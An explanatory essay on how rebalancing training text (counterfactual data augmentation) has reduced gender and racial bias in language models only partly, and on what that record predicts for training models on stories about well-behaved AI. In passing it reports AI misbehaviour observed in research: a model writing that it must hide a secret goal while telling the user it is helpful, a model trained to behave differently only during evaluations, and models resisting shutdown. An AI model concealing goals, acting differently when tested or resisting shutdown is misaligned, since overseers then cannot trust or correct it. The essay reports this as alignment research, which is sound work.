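# What the record of debiasing by data rebalancing predicts for stories written to change how AI models see themselves

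## What balancing a corpus changes, and what it means for a model to have a picture of itself

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Developers make one by feeding an enormous amount of writing through a neural network and adjusting it in tiny steps until it predicts the next word well. The finished model reproduces patterns in that writing, including stereotypes. English text tends to call nurses "she" and engineers "he", so a model trained on it tends to do the same.

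Since 2018, researchers have tried to remove gender and racial stereotypes from language models through corpus rebalancing, which changes the mix of training text by swapping words, adding sentences, or deleting or reweighting documents. The models' scores on bias measures often improved, but in many cases much of the bias stayed in the model or came back somewhere the measures did not cover.

AI companies now use a similar tool for another purpose. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, has trained models on stories in which AI systems behave admirably, hoping to get a better-behaved assistant. Debiasing has a much longer record than these stories do, so it may help predict whether they will change how an assistant acts or mainly how it describes itself.

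### How a model gets its associations

The mechanism is easiest to see in word embeddings, an older technology that gives each word a single list of numbers, its vector. An embedding program slides a window along the text and counts which words turn up near which others. George, Chew and Needell (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*, for instance, set the window to 15 words and counted only pairs within the same sentence. The program then looks for vectors whose geometry reproduces those counts, so that words which keep similar company point in similar directions. The usual measure of similar direction is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

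cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

For plain counts, it ranges from 0, when two words never appear near any of the same words, to 1, when they appear near the same words in the same proportions.

Such a system can pick up a stereotype without anyone writing it in. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) examined a popular embedding trained on Google News. Subtracting the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king", and analogies like this made embeddings exciting. It also gives roughly the same result as subtracting "homemaker" from "computer programmer".

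"Male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse" because writers leave the expected gender unstated. Yet the vector for "nurse" lies closer to the female words, which simple counting of pairs would not have produced. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to the second-order character of the method. A word's position depends on all the words it appears with, including words that have nothing to do with gender by definition. This is a strength of embeddings, but it also makes their stereotypes hard to remove.

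Transformers, the kind of network behind current chatbots, have largely replaced word embeddings. They compute a new vector for each word in each context, and predicting text well takes much more than tracking which words go together. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a short story that a Claude model completed before it had any training as an assistant. In the story, Linda asks her former colleague David for a job reference, David secretly wants the job, and the reference turns out lukewarm. To continue that story plausibly, a model needs some representation of what David wants. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, call the characters that a model can write in this way personas.

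Training an assistant takes three stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict general text, such as books, news, code, and forum threads. This produces a base model, which continues documents and has no settled character. Midtraining continues the same task on a smaller, selected mix of documents. In post-training, developers train the model on conversations between a user and an assistant. They supply example answers, then reinforce helpful and accurate responses and discourage harmful ones.

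Even before post-training, a base model works as a crude assistant if someone gives it a transcript with an "Assistant" in it and lets it write that character's next line. Marks and colleagues hold that post-training mostly selects and refines one of the many personas that pretraining made available. If that is right, the pretraining text about AI assistants matters a good deal.

A researcher who wants to remove an association from a model can edit the training text, edit the word vectors after training, or train the model's answers directly. Bolukbasi and colleagues edited the vectors by finding a "gender direction" in the embedding and removing it from words that should be neutral. The stories about good AIs are a way of editing the training text, and the best-known method of that kind is counterfactual data augmentation.

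### The augmentation procedure

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) named and defined the method in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*. The method starts from a hand-picked list of gendered word pairs. *It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019) gives the number of pairs as 124. The list includes obvious pairs, such as he/she, king/queen and actor/actress, and some less obvious ones, such as stags/hinds and murderer/murderess.

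A program then copies the corpus and replaces every listed word in the copy with its partner. "The woman cleaned the kitchen" becomes "the man cleaned the kitchen". Words not on the list stay the same.

Blindly swapping gendered words produces false or broken sentences, so Lu and colleagues added exceptions. The program doesn't swap a gendered word that refers to someone with a proper name; otherwise Queen Elizabeth would become King Elizabeth. Finding these cases requires annotations that mark which words refer to the same person. Because "her" can correspond to either "him" or "his", the program uses part-of-speech tags to choose between them, turning "her teacher was proud of her" into "his teacher was proud of him".

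Finally, the model trains on the original and the copy together. Training on the copy alone would only turn the stereotype round. In symbols, take a dataset D of inputs x with correct answers y, and write c for the swap. The augmented dataset is

D ∪ {(c(x), y) : (x, y) in D}

The answer y does not change. If the task is to work out whom a pronoun refers to, "The doctor ran because he is late" and "The doctor ran because she is late" both go into training with the answer "the doctor", so gender stops being a useful clue. A language model has no separate answers to keep fixed, so it trains on both versions of the text.

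The exceptions reduce the swap's measured effect. In a small language model of 2018, Lu and colleagues measured bias as the difference between the model's log-probability for an occupation after "He is a" and after "She is a". The blind swap cut the average difference by 85 percent, and the careful swap cut it by 46 percent. They also pointed out that the blind swap should do well on this test because the same swap generates the test sentences. When a debiasing method and its test use the same word list, the test will tend to show improvement, whatever has happened in the rest of the model.

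Hall Maudslay and colleagues noticed that names cause a worse problem. Suppose a text about Tom continues, "He is a successful and powerful executive." Because "he" refers to Tom, the program does not swap it, but it still copies the sentence, so the corpus now links "he" to "executive" twice as often as before. They fixed this by swapping first names too, pairing the 2,500 most common names of each gender by frequency and by how strongly each name marks gender. They also stopped duplicating text. In their variant, counterfactual data substitution, each document has a 50% chance of being swapped and is otherwise left unchanged.

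Word lists still produce clumsy substitutions. Tokpo and Calders (2023), in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, ran the version with names on real biographies, and it changed an accountant's Bachelor and Masters to "Spinster and Mistresses". The basic idea is still in use. The experiments in *Rewriting History* (2025) find training documents that mention a profession on which a model shows bias, and change all the stereotypical pronouns in them to the opposite gender, whether or not they refer to the person in that profession.

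### What the swap leaves in place

Suppose that in a corpus "nurse" occurs near "she" 90 times and near "he" 10 times. The swapped copy adds 10 occurrences near "she" and 90 near "he". The augmented corpus then has 100 of each, so "nurse" no longer occurs more often near "she" than near "he".

Now take two context words that are on nobody's list, "gentle" and "tools", and count how often each turns up near three occupations.

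| Occupation | "gentle", before | "tools", before | "gentle", after | "tools", after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 60 | 5 | 120 | 10 |
| receptionist | 50 | 10 | 100 | 20 |
| electrician | 5 | 60 | 10 | 120 |

Before augmentation, the similarity of nurse to receptionist is

(60 × 50 + 5 × 10) / (√(60² + 5²) × √(50² + 10²)) = 3050 / 3070 ≈ 0.99

and the similarity of nurse to electrician is 600 / 3625 ≈ 0.17. Augmentation doubles every count in the table. That multiplies the top and the bottom of each fraction by four, so the similarities stay at 0.99 and 0.17. "Nurse" has lost its pronoun and kept its neighbours.

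A direct association links a neutral word to an explicit group word, such as "nurse" to "she". An indirect association links neutral words that share a stereotype, such as "nurse" and "receptionist". In the example, augmentation removed the direct association but not the indirect one.

The example is slightly too simple because it leaves the pronouns out of the similarity. Suppose "electrician" mirrors "nurse", appearing with "he" 90 times and "she" 10 times. Over all four columns, the similarity of nurse to electrician rises from 0.20 to 0.65 after augmentation, because each word now appears 100 times with each pronoun. So balancing the pronouns does make the occupations somewhat more similar. But a real vocabulary has far more than four columns. Bolukbasi and colleagues worked with 26,377 words after filtering, while 124 swapped pairs cover only 248 words. Most of the similarity between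 occupations probably comes from columns that the swap doesn't change.

Not all indirect association is bias. Bolukbasi and colleagues, who introduced the distinction between direct and indirect bias, found that "receptionist" is much closer to "softball" than to "football", and estimated that gender accounts for 67 percent of that difference. "Pitcher" is also closer to "softball", but gender accounts for about none of the difference, because pitchers play softball. "Mathematician" and "geometry" both have a strong male association, but they would belong together anyway. Driving indirect association to zero therefore wouldn't fix it, and it is hard to say what the right level would be.

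George and colleagues worked out what a proper correction would involve in one simple case. Suppose writers mention male engineers twice as often as female engineers, and each mention of a male engineer is three times as likely to call him handsome. If writers mentioned both equally, "handsome" would appear beside "engineer" only 6/7 as often as it does now. Swapping pronouns cannot produce this reduction, because changing "He is a handsome engineer" to "She is a handsome engineer" leaves the two neutral words side by side.

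They also measured it in 2023, on word embeddings trained ten times over. They used the Word Embedding Association Test, which measures how much closer each of two sets of target words lies to one set of attribute words than to another, then divides the difference between the two sets by the spread of the scores. Zero means no stereotype and a negative score means a reversed one. On the direct test, which links mathematics and art to masculine and feminine words, counterfactual data substitution moved the median score from 0.90 to −0.73. This overcorrected the stereotype, making art the masculine subject. The same substitution hardly changed related associations. On an indirect test linking stereotypically male and female professions to adjectives such as "tough" and "sentimental", the median fell from 1.14 to 1.03. On a test linking the same adjectives to mathematics and art, the score rose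 from 1.31 to 1.38.

Indirect association can still be reduced. Hall Maudslay and colleagues reported in 2019 that plain augmentation failed to reduce it, but that also swapping names, which changed more of the text, cut gender clustering among stereotyped words by 49 percent on average. George and colleagues got a more modest improvement by directly adjusting the counts of neutral word pairs, which lowered the professions score from 1.14 to 0.81.

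Later studies find the same stereotypes in chatbots and their training data. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) reports that almost all of 22 language models, given neutral prompts about 40 occupations, overproduced "she" for stereotypically female jobs and "he" for stereotypically male ones. Nobody had carefully rebalanced these models, so the result shows that the problem persists, not that augmentation fails on chatbots. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) bears more directly on the method. It examines a large set of example answers used in post-training, in which female-coded words outnumber male-coded words by 7.7 percent. Yet for most of the 284 occupations in the study, the people mentioned are predominantly male. A corpus can therefore have as many female-coded words as male-coded ones, or more, and still associate most occupations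 with men.

### What a self-model is

Stories about AI are also meant to change associations, but with the model's own role rather than with nurses or engineers. "Self-model" here means what these stories aim to change. It covers how a model describes itself, which AI behaviors it gives high probability to in text, and how it acts as the assistant.

Marks and colleagues give an example of each. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies", which is a false claim about itself. It probably did so because most of the personas available from pretraining are human, and a human would write "our ancestors".

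As an example of expectation, Marks and colleagues wrote the start of a private thought for Claude Opus 4, saying roughly that it should be careful not to reveal its secret goal, and let the model finish. The model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. An AI that turns the world into paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI risk, and they think it extremely implausible that post-training had rewarded anything like that. The model had supplied a typical goal for an AI with a secret, much as a word embedding supplies "homemaker".

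The example of conduct comes from a 2023 experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but on no examples of Pangolin doing so. When they later told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. Declarative text describing an assistant had changed what the model did in that role. In a later experiment of this kind, researchers trained a model on documents stating that it adds a certain kind of annotation to its code only during evaluations, and the model then behaved that way. Machine-written texts like these, in the style of ordinary web pages, are called synthetic documents, and the newer work on self-models uses them as training data.

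The paperclip case is a reason not to treat all this as a single character that the model either has or lacks. After the thought about its secret goal, the model told the user in the same response, in the usual way, that it aimed to be genuinely helpful. What it said about itself differed from what it had filled in, a few lines earlier, for an AI with something to hide, and someone who read only the visible answer would have noticed nothing wrong.

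### The self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis

An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. Many people have written about that danger in novels, research papers and forum posts, and most of this writing is available as training text. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2 March 2025), Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who posts as TurnTrout, suggested that this text may help cause the misalignment it describes. On his account, a powerful model trained to predict a blog post saying that powerful models will probably have bad goals becomes more likely to adopt bad goals.

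*Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* raises the concern that training a model on text asserting that AIs deceive might strengthen the model's own tendency to deceive. The obvious objection, which came up in the replies, is that a sufficiently capable system would work out on its own that deception is useful, so hiding the idea from it would achieve little. Turner answered that this misunderstands the claim, which is compatible with a model knowing that deception exists. The hypothesis is about whether a model associates deception with its own role, much as it might associate "nurse" with "she", rather than whether it knows about deception.

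Turner did not want people to stop writing about the risks. He added a note to the post telling readers to intervene on AI training and leave human conversations alone, and he doubted that self-censorship could noticeably change trillions of words of training text.

Three months later, in *the void*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2025) approached the idea through the history of chatbots. When developers first asked base models to play a helpful AI assistant, no such assistant existed, so the training text had no record of how one behaves. The developers gave only a thin description, and the model had to fill in the rest from other text, increasingly from what people had written about AI, including their fears. In follow-up comments, nostalgebraist complained that writing about AI is specific and imaginative about how an AI might harm people but vague about what a good one would be like. Nostalgebraist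 suggested adding detailed accounts of the AI that people would actually want, which is very close to proposing the stories that developers now write.

Several alignment researchers doubted that the effect would be large. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic offered a toy calculation in which a base model has only two personas, one good and one bad. More discussion of misalignment in the pretraining text might shift the odds between them by a couple of bits, a factor of about four. Post-training applies many orders of magnitude more pressure, so it determines which persona the model ends up with. If Hubinger is right, post-training should outweigh the encouraging stories proposed as a remedy as well as the frightening ones.

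Sam Marks, replying to the same essay, thought that surrounding AIs with hopeful text might help a bit, but not much overall. One of his reasons was that imperfect training will sometimes reward bad behaviour, regardless of what is in the stories. By February 2026, Marks and his co-authors said they were excited about adding good AI role models to training data. The positions are compatible, since a developer can deliberately add many stories, but his earlier objection still applies.

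The writer known as janus raised a different problem in a thought experiment about Sydney, the erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, which was widely discussed online. Suppose later models tend to slip into acting like Sydney, and developers respond by penalising every mention of it. Janus expected such a model to become unwilling to talk about Sydney while keeping what it had learned, and thought the habit of concealment might spread. This predicted outcome resembles the pattern in the word counts above, where training removes the explicit word but leaves related words.

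There was little evidence for the hypothesis at first. In *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner told Transformer that it was still "pretty hypothetical". Tice and colleagues (2026) have since tested it in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining models from scratch on different mixes of text about AI. One reader of *the void* pointed out that an assistant says no when asked whether it would resist being shut down, but models have resisted in some experiments. Any such test has to deal with this discrepancy.

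A story about an honest AI adds a few more instances of "AI" appearing near "honest". But what an assistant does when someone moves to shut it down, or when it could cheat on a task unobserved, may depend much more on the associations of words such as "shutdown", "oversight", "goal" and "test", which the story's author may never have thought to include. The debiasing record bears on whether changing the explicit association also changes these other associations, or whether the model describes itself better while they stay much the same.

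## Training experiments: how behaviour changes when the text is balanced

The most direct test of balancing is to train the same model twice, once on the original text and once on the balanced text, and compare the two on the same test. Researchers have done this since 2018 with pronoun resolvers, language models and image models. The balanced model usually does better on the test its makers were targeting, sometimes by a wide margin. On other tests the improvement tends to be smaller, and sometimes disappears.

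### Pronouns and occupations

Several of these experiments use coreference resolution, the task of working out which words in a text refer to the same person. Stereotypes show up easily in this task. When a sentence mentions a nurse and then "he", the system can link "he" to someone else because most nurses in its training text were women.

Lu and colleagues trained two neural coreference systems on about 2,400 documents, with and without an added copy in which gendered words were swapped. They compared how strongly each system linked "he" and "she" to an occupation in simple sentences such as "The plumber ate because he was hungry". Adding the swapped copy cut the average difference by 66 percent in one system and 68 percent in the other, and changed accuracy on ordinary text by 0.2 points or less.

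Lu and colleagues also tried editing the ready-made word vectors before training, using the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues. This cut the difference by only 32 percent in one system and 15 percent in the other. The system with the smaller reduction keeps adjusting its vectors as it trains, and they concluded that it had relearned the bias from the text. When they swapped the text and also edited that system's vectors both before and after training, it favoured women about as strongly as the original had favoured men.

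When trained on the original text, the systems became more biased as they got better at their task, presumably because a stereotype helps to predict text that contains it. Their bias grew much less when the training text also included the swapped copy.

In the same year, *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution: Evaluation and Debiasing Methods* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced WinoBias, a test that later researchers reused. It has 3,160 sentences about 40 occupations, half held mostly by men and half mostly by women, according to US labour statistics. The harder sentences follow the pattern of "The mechanic called the receptionist because she had finished the repair". Grammar doesn't settle who "she" is, so a reader has to know that mechanics do repairs. A system that relies on stereotype will pick the receptionist.

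The best neural system of the time had an F1 score of 74.9 on the harder sentences when the right answer fitted the stereotype and 47.7 when it went against it. (F1 combines how many links a system finds with how many of them are right.) Zhao and colleagues then trained the system on original and gender-swapped text, with people's names replaced by placeholders, and gave it word vectors with the gender direction removed. The gap fell from 27.2 points to 2.1 and was no longer statistically significant. On a separate set of sentences used during development, the swap and placeholders alone cut the gap from 26.6 points to 5.9, and adding the edited vectors cut it to 1.1.

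The gap closed because the score on stereotyped sentences dropped to 62.4 and the score on the others rose to 60.3. The average stayed at 61.3. So the system stopped using gender as a shortcut, which was the aim, but it got no better at working out who does repairs.

The shortcut also mattered less in ordinary text, which usually contains enough other clues. When Zhao and colleagues reversed the genders in a set of real documents, the neural system's score moved by only half a point, even when it had not been trained on the swapped data.

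### The same model on other tests

Webster, Wang and colleagues at Google (2020) extended the swap from coreference systems, which do one job, to the pretraining of general language models. In *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, they pretrained BERT Large and ALBERT Large from scratch on text that included each gendered sentence in both its original and its swapped form. BERT Large has 334 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which was large for 2020 but is tiny now.

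The study is unusually informative because the researchers used four different tests. In the sentence similarity test, the model rated how close "A nurse is walking" is to "A man is walking" and to "A woman is walking". For this test and the coreference test, the bias score is the correlation between the model's gender preference for each job and the real share of women in that job. In the biography test, the model named the profession of each person in a set of real biographies from the web. The bias score there is the rate at which the model's accuracy gap between men and women grows with the gender imbalance of the profession. In the last test, the model filled in blanks in sentences such as "Maria studied ___ at college", and the researchers counted the completions that depended significantly on gender.

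| Test (lower means less bias) | BERT, original text | BERT, with swaps | ALBERT, original text | ALBERT, with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Real biographies | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Blanks after gendered nouns | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Blanks after first names | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.7 |

On the sentence-similarity test, the swap almost completely succeeded for BERT, although results varied a lot between training runs, and task accuracy dropped by at most a point. But Webster and colleagues noticed that the tests that improved most all use the same list of gendered words as the swap. The list didn't include first names, which Hall Maudslay and colleagues had proposed swapping the year before. When the fill-in-the-blank test used first names, results barely changed for BERT and got slightly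 worse for ALBERT.

Results on the biographies didn't improve either. Webster and colleagues advise against reading much into this, because some of the dataset's labels are wrong. They also point out that a model with no concept of gender would get a perfect score on all the other tests, but to do equally well on men's and women's biographies, a model may have to account for differences in how people write about them. Those differences are largely in neutral words, which a pronoun swap doesn't change.

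### Race, religion and age

A word list can swap gender fairly easily, because English marks it on very common pronouns. Race and age have no such markers, and a word like "black" usually just names a colour. In *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) instead trained a network to do the rewriting. They paid crowdworkers to produce 98,583 examples, each changing the gender, race or age of someone in a passage and editing the rest to match. In one example, a passage about Queen Victoria complaining about living with her mother is changed to refer to "King Victor" and "his mother".

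They ran the rewriter over the training text of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and pretrained a new model, FairBERTa, on the result, once with 16 gigabytes of text and once with 160. One of their tests compares the likelihoods a model assigns to the same sentence with different descriptions of a person, and reports the share of description pairs whose likelihoods differ significantly. With the smaller corpus, that share fell from 36.1 to 19.9 percent for gender, from 27.3 to 23.8 for race and from 42.9 to 38.9 for age. With the larger one, it fell only from 40.6 to 35.7 percent for gender, hardly changed for race, and rose from 36.4 to 41.7 for age.

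The other tests gave mixed results. The share of word and sentence association tests that showed significant bias fell from 60.0 to 36.7 percent with the larger corpus. CrowS-Pairs is a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence fits a stereotype and the other doesn't. An unbiased model should prefer the stereotyped sentence half the time. For race, the rate rose from 53.9 to 57.6 percent, further from that target. Qian and colleagues suspect noise in CrowS-Pairs. For age, they point to the many ways of expressing it. A rewriter can handle "eleven years old", but "I was born 25 years ago" takes arithmetic.

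The widest comparison from this period is *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021). Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy took models that had already been trained and trained them further on Wikipedia sentences with the relevant words swapped (for religion, "church" for "mosque"). The table shows the results for the small versions of BERT and GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI. On the association test, zero means no bias, and on the other two benchmarks, 50 is neutral.

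| Model and attribute | Sentence association | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gender | 0.62 → 0.72 | 60.3 → 59.6 | 57.3 → 56.1 |
| GPT-2, gender | 0.11 → 0.48 | 62.7 → 64.0 | 56.9 → 56.9 |
| BERT, race | 0.62 → 0.57 | 57.0 → 56.7 | 62.3 → 56.7 |
| GPT-2, race | 0.45 → 0.14 | 58.9 → 57.3 | 59.7 → 60.7 |
| BERT, religion | 0.49 → 0.34 | 59.7 → 58.4 | 62.9 → 60.0 |
| GPT-2, religion | 0.38 → 0.14 | 63.3 → 63.6 | 62.9 → 51.4 |

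Meade and colleagues tested five debiasing techniques and concluded that they work less consistently for biases other than gender. The results for augmentation alone, in these two models, suggest the opposite. Ten of the twelve scores for race and religion improved, compared with two of the six for gender. But many of the changes are under two points, and the biggest drop on CrowS-Pairs, for GPT-2 and religion, is based on 105 examples.

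The swaps may not have caused all of this. The survey also tested further training on unswapped Wikipedia sentences with increased dropout, which means randomly switching off more of the network than usual. GPT-2's association scores were 0.48 for gender, 0.16 for race and 0.13 for religion, almost the same as with the swaps. On CrowS-Pairs the religion score fell to 52.4. Dropout is also meant to reduce bias, so this isn't a clean control. But the two treatments are very different and changed the scores in similar ways, so the most likely explanation is the extra training on Wikipedia that they share.

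### Early and late edits

Balancing a whole pretraining corpus is expensive, so it matters whether changing only the data used late in training is enough. The same question applies to stories about AI, which developers can add at the end of pretraining or in midtraining.

The best-controlled test of editing the text late in training comes from *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023). Pythia is a family of open language models trained on the same text in the same order, with copies saved at many points during training. The researchers took saved copies of four models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and repeated the last 7 percent of training on the same text, but with feminine pronouns in place of masculine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also tried the last 21 percent.

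Models of every size gave fewer stereotyped answers on WinoBias, and the largest went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. CrowS-Pairs scores also improved, most clearly in the larger models, which had started out more biased. General language ability hardly changed.

This replacement went only one way, so it was a stronger intervention than balancing. In the last stretch of training, the text described both engineers and nurses as female and almost never contained "he". The reversal in the largest model suggests that its associations with particular jobs changed, not just its general tendency to write "she". Half the occupations in WinoBias are mostly female, so a model that always chose "she" should score about 50 percent.

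Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, separated these two effects in models that match images to captions. They trained more than 150 such models, each on a billion image-text pairs, and rebalanced the data by changing which examples the model saw. They distinguished two kinds of bias. Representation bias is a general lean towards one group, such as rating "man" as a better label than "woman" for pictures that contain no evidence either way. Association bias is a tie between a group and something else. For a group s and an occupation y, it is the difference

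| E[y given s = 1] − E[y given s = 0] |

taken for whichever pair of group and occupation makes it largest. If the model's average score for "pilot" is 0.12 on pictures of men and 0.02 on pictures of women, the association bias for that pair is 0.10.

Balancing the data reduced both the general lean and the ties to occupations. The general lean followed whatever data the model was trained on last, even if that was only the final tenth of training. The ties to occupations changed gradually, in proportion to the total time spent on balanced data, whether that time came early or late. So a short period of balanced data at the end of training can change the general lean with little effect on the ties to occupations.

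If the pattern carries over to text about AI, a batch of stories late in training might quickly change how a model describes an AI when nothing else in the context matters. Changing the association between, say, "shutdown" and "resist" would take more stories. This is an extrapolation from image models, and Pythia's largest model is some evidence against it, since altering the text in 7 percent of training was enough to reverse its stereotypes about jobs. But that intervention covered all the text in that part of training, whereas the stories would be mixed with many other documents.

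### The coverage problem

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, argue that a model learns only about the features that the edits touch, which could explain why an edit fixes one test and not another. They studied tasks unrelated to gender, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which annotators had made small edits that flip the right answer. For example, "the children are eating something" follows from a sentence about two children eating a pizza, but it no longer follows once "eating something" is changed to "drinking something".

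Suppose every edited pair, like this one, changes only a verb, and the change flips the answer. The model learns to rely on verbs and ignore everything else, including the number of children. It will then fail on a pair that changes "two children" to "three children", which a model trained on ordinary data might have got right.

Joshi and He prove a version of this for a simple linear model. The input has reliable features, which always go with the right answer, and a spurious one, which goes with it only in the training data. If the edits change all the reliable features, the model learns to ignore the spurious one, as intended. If they change only some, the rest look just as irrelevant as the spurious feature, and the model discards them too. Under the assumptions of the proof, where the reliable features have a total signal strength of 1, augmentation does more harm than good whenever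 the edited features account for less than

(1 + √13) / 6 ≈ 0.77

of it. An edit that covers half of what matters is then worse than no edit.

Real models behaved somewhat like this. Joshi and He trained RoBERTa on 1,400 examples in which every edit inserted words. The model was 79.3 percent accurate on new insertions, against 74.9 percent for one trained on the same number of ordinary examples. But it did worse than the other model on edits that replaced single words (67.8 percent against 75.2) and on edits that added or removed a negation (55.0 against 69.3). In a question-answering dataset, however, training on word replacements helped with several other kinds of edit. And when Joshi and He mixed in more kinds of edit without changing the number of examples, accuracy on a different dataset rose.

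A gender swap works the opposite way, changing the pronoun and keeping the answer. But it too leaves neutral clues such as "gentle" and "tools" unchanged, so the lesson about coverage applies by analogy. There is one fairly direct test of that lesson for gender.

Webster and colleagues swapped only first names beginning with A to M and then looked at names beginning with N to Z. When they drew replacement names at random from either gender, the number of gendered completions fell by about two thirds for the names they had swapped (from 3.9 to 1.2) and by about a fifth for the names they hadn't (from 2.5 to 2.0). They rightly found the spread encouraging, because it means the model had learned something about gender in general as well as about particular names. The difference also gives a rough idea of how much weaker the effect is one step outside the list. A tendency to describe women engineers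 as "supportive" is much further from the swapped names than "Nancy" is from "Maria".

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested on images whether balancing more concepts reduces bias further. They reasoned that a model might still link pilots with men after the data was balanced for both, because cockpits look like machines and machines are associated with men elsewhere in the data. So they asked a language model to list such linking concepts, which they call proxies, including "computer" and "briefcase", and removed the correlation between gender and each of them. Compared with balancing without proxies, this further reduced the model's general lean towards one gender but strengthened its ties between gender and occupations. They attribute this to the added constraints competing with the original ones, because the data cannot satisfy so many at once.

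Edits can also strengthen associations that nobody meant to change. An easy way for annotators to turn a true conclusion into a contradiction is to insert "not". In the data that Joshi and He studied, sentences with a negation were already mostly contradictions, and the edited examples made this more lopsided. Models trained on those examples did worse on sentences that contain a negation but aren't contradictions, scoring 49.6 percent against 57.5 in one test. The annotators were trying to remove shortcuts, but their habit of inserting "not" strengthened this one. Writers of stories about AI have habits too, and a thousand stories with the same kind of plot could teach a model to recognise the plot.

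### When balancing is enough

Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, approach the mixed record from causal theory. Call the thing to predict Y (the job, say), the unwanted attribute Z (the gender) and the input X. Balancing reweights every example by

P(Y) × P(Z) / P(Y, Z)

which makes common combinations count for less and rare ones for more. Suppose there are 100 nurses and 100 electricians in a corpus, 90 of the nurses are women and 90 of the electricians are men. Female nurses make up 45 percent of the people, but would make up 25 percent if job and gender were unrelated, so each gets a weight of 0.25 / 0.45, or about 0.56. Each male nurse gets 0.25 / 0.05, which is 5. After weighting, gender alone tells you nothing about the job.

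Whether this is enough depends on the rest of the input. Schrouff and colleagues divide X into a part with causal links only to the job, a part with causal links only to gender, and an entangled part with links to both. They prove that balancing gives the best possible model, and one whose error rate stays the same however job and gender happen to correlate, if two conditions hold in the original data:

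1. Among people of the same gender, the gender-related and entangled parts of the input carry no information about the job or about the purely job-related part.
2. Among people with the same job, the purely job-related part carries no information about gender.

The conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, so balancing can still work when they fail. But they explain several outcomes that otherwise look arbitrary.

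The demonstration uses pictures of handwritten digits. The model must tell small digits from large ones, and the colour of a strip of red or blue noise at the top of each picture usually indicates the answer. This setup meets the conditions, and balancing works well. On pictures where colour and digit are unrelated, balancing raised accuracy for the worst-off combination from 38 to 84 percent. A small classifier used to predict the colour from the model's internal state was right almost every time before balancing and no better than chance afterwards.

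The researchers then added a green cross whose position also correlated with the answer, and balanced only the colour. Accuracy was 65 percent overall and 56 percent for the worst-off group. In another variant, the colour of the strip depended on both the digit and the unwanted attribute, so the two were entangled in the picture itself. Balancing failed completely in this variant, and accuracy for the worst-off group was 0 percent.

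In a more realistic test, a model had to detect blond hair in photographs of celebrities. About half the women in the dataset have blond hair, compared with about 7 percent of the men. Balancing raised accuracy for the worst-off group from 31 to 67 percent, still well below the overall accuracy of 84 percent. Follow-up tests pointed to another factor correlated with both hair colour and gender. Schrouff and colleagues found no single attribute that could explain this factor and suggest that many small effects might add up.

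Gender in ordinary text is probably more like the celebrities than the coloured digits. Writers describe women and men differently in many small ways, and words such as "gentle" are associated with both certain jobs and a gender. If so, balancing the text should produce a real but incomplete improvement, which is what the record shows.

The theory also suggests caution about combining remedies. Balancing can create new dependencies in the data as well as remove the unwanted link, and a second method that assumes these dependencies are absent may then discard useful information. Schrouff and colleagues saw this on product reviews, where a penalty made the model more robust on the original data but, at moderate strengths, less robust on the balanced data. The coreference system that went from favouring men to favouring women after several treatments may be a simpler case of the same problem.

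### Richer rewrites and better evidence

Current work still starts from the swap but tries to make the new text less mechanical. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) first swap the gendered words in a sentence, then have a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rephrase the result with more context. They sample several rephrasings of each new sentence from the small model they want to debias, group the ones that mean the same thing, and measure how much the meanings vary. They discard the sentences with the most variation (for example, the top 30 percent) and train the small model on the rest. They report less bias than with the plain swap, without the usual loss of fluency, in five models including BERT, GPT-2 and the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2.

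Added context might help with coverage, because it puts new neutral words next to the swapped ones. But it could also hurt, because the larger model learned from ordinary text, and when it fills out a sentence about a female plumber it may well choose details that ordinary text associates with women. Comparing pronoun scores before and after wouldn't reveal this. Parihar and colleagues also tested BERT and GPT-2 on practical tasks, including biographies, but for the other three models they measured only how much the models preferred stereotyped sentences.

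A training experiment is strong evidence about causes if the comparison is fair, as it was in the Pythia runs. Apart from the pronouns, those runs used the same text in the same order and started from the same point, so the change in pronouns must have caused the change in scores. Comparing two finished models with different training histories could not establish this.

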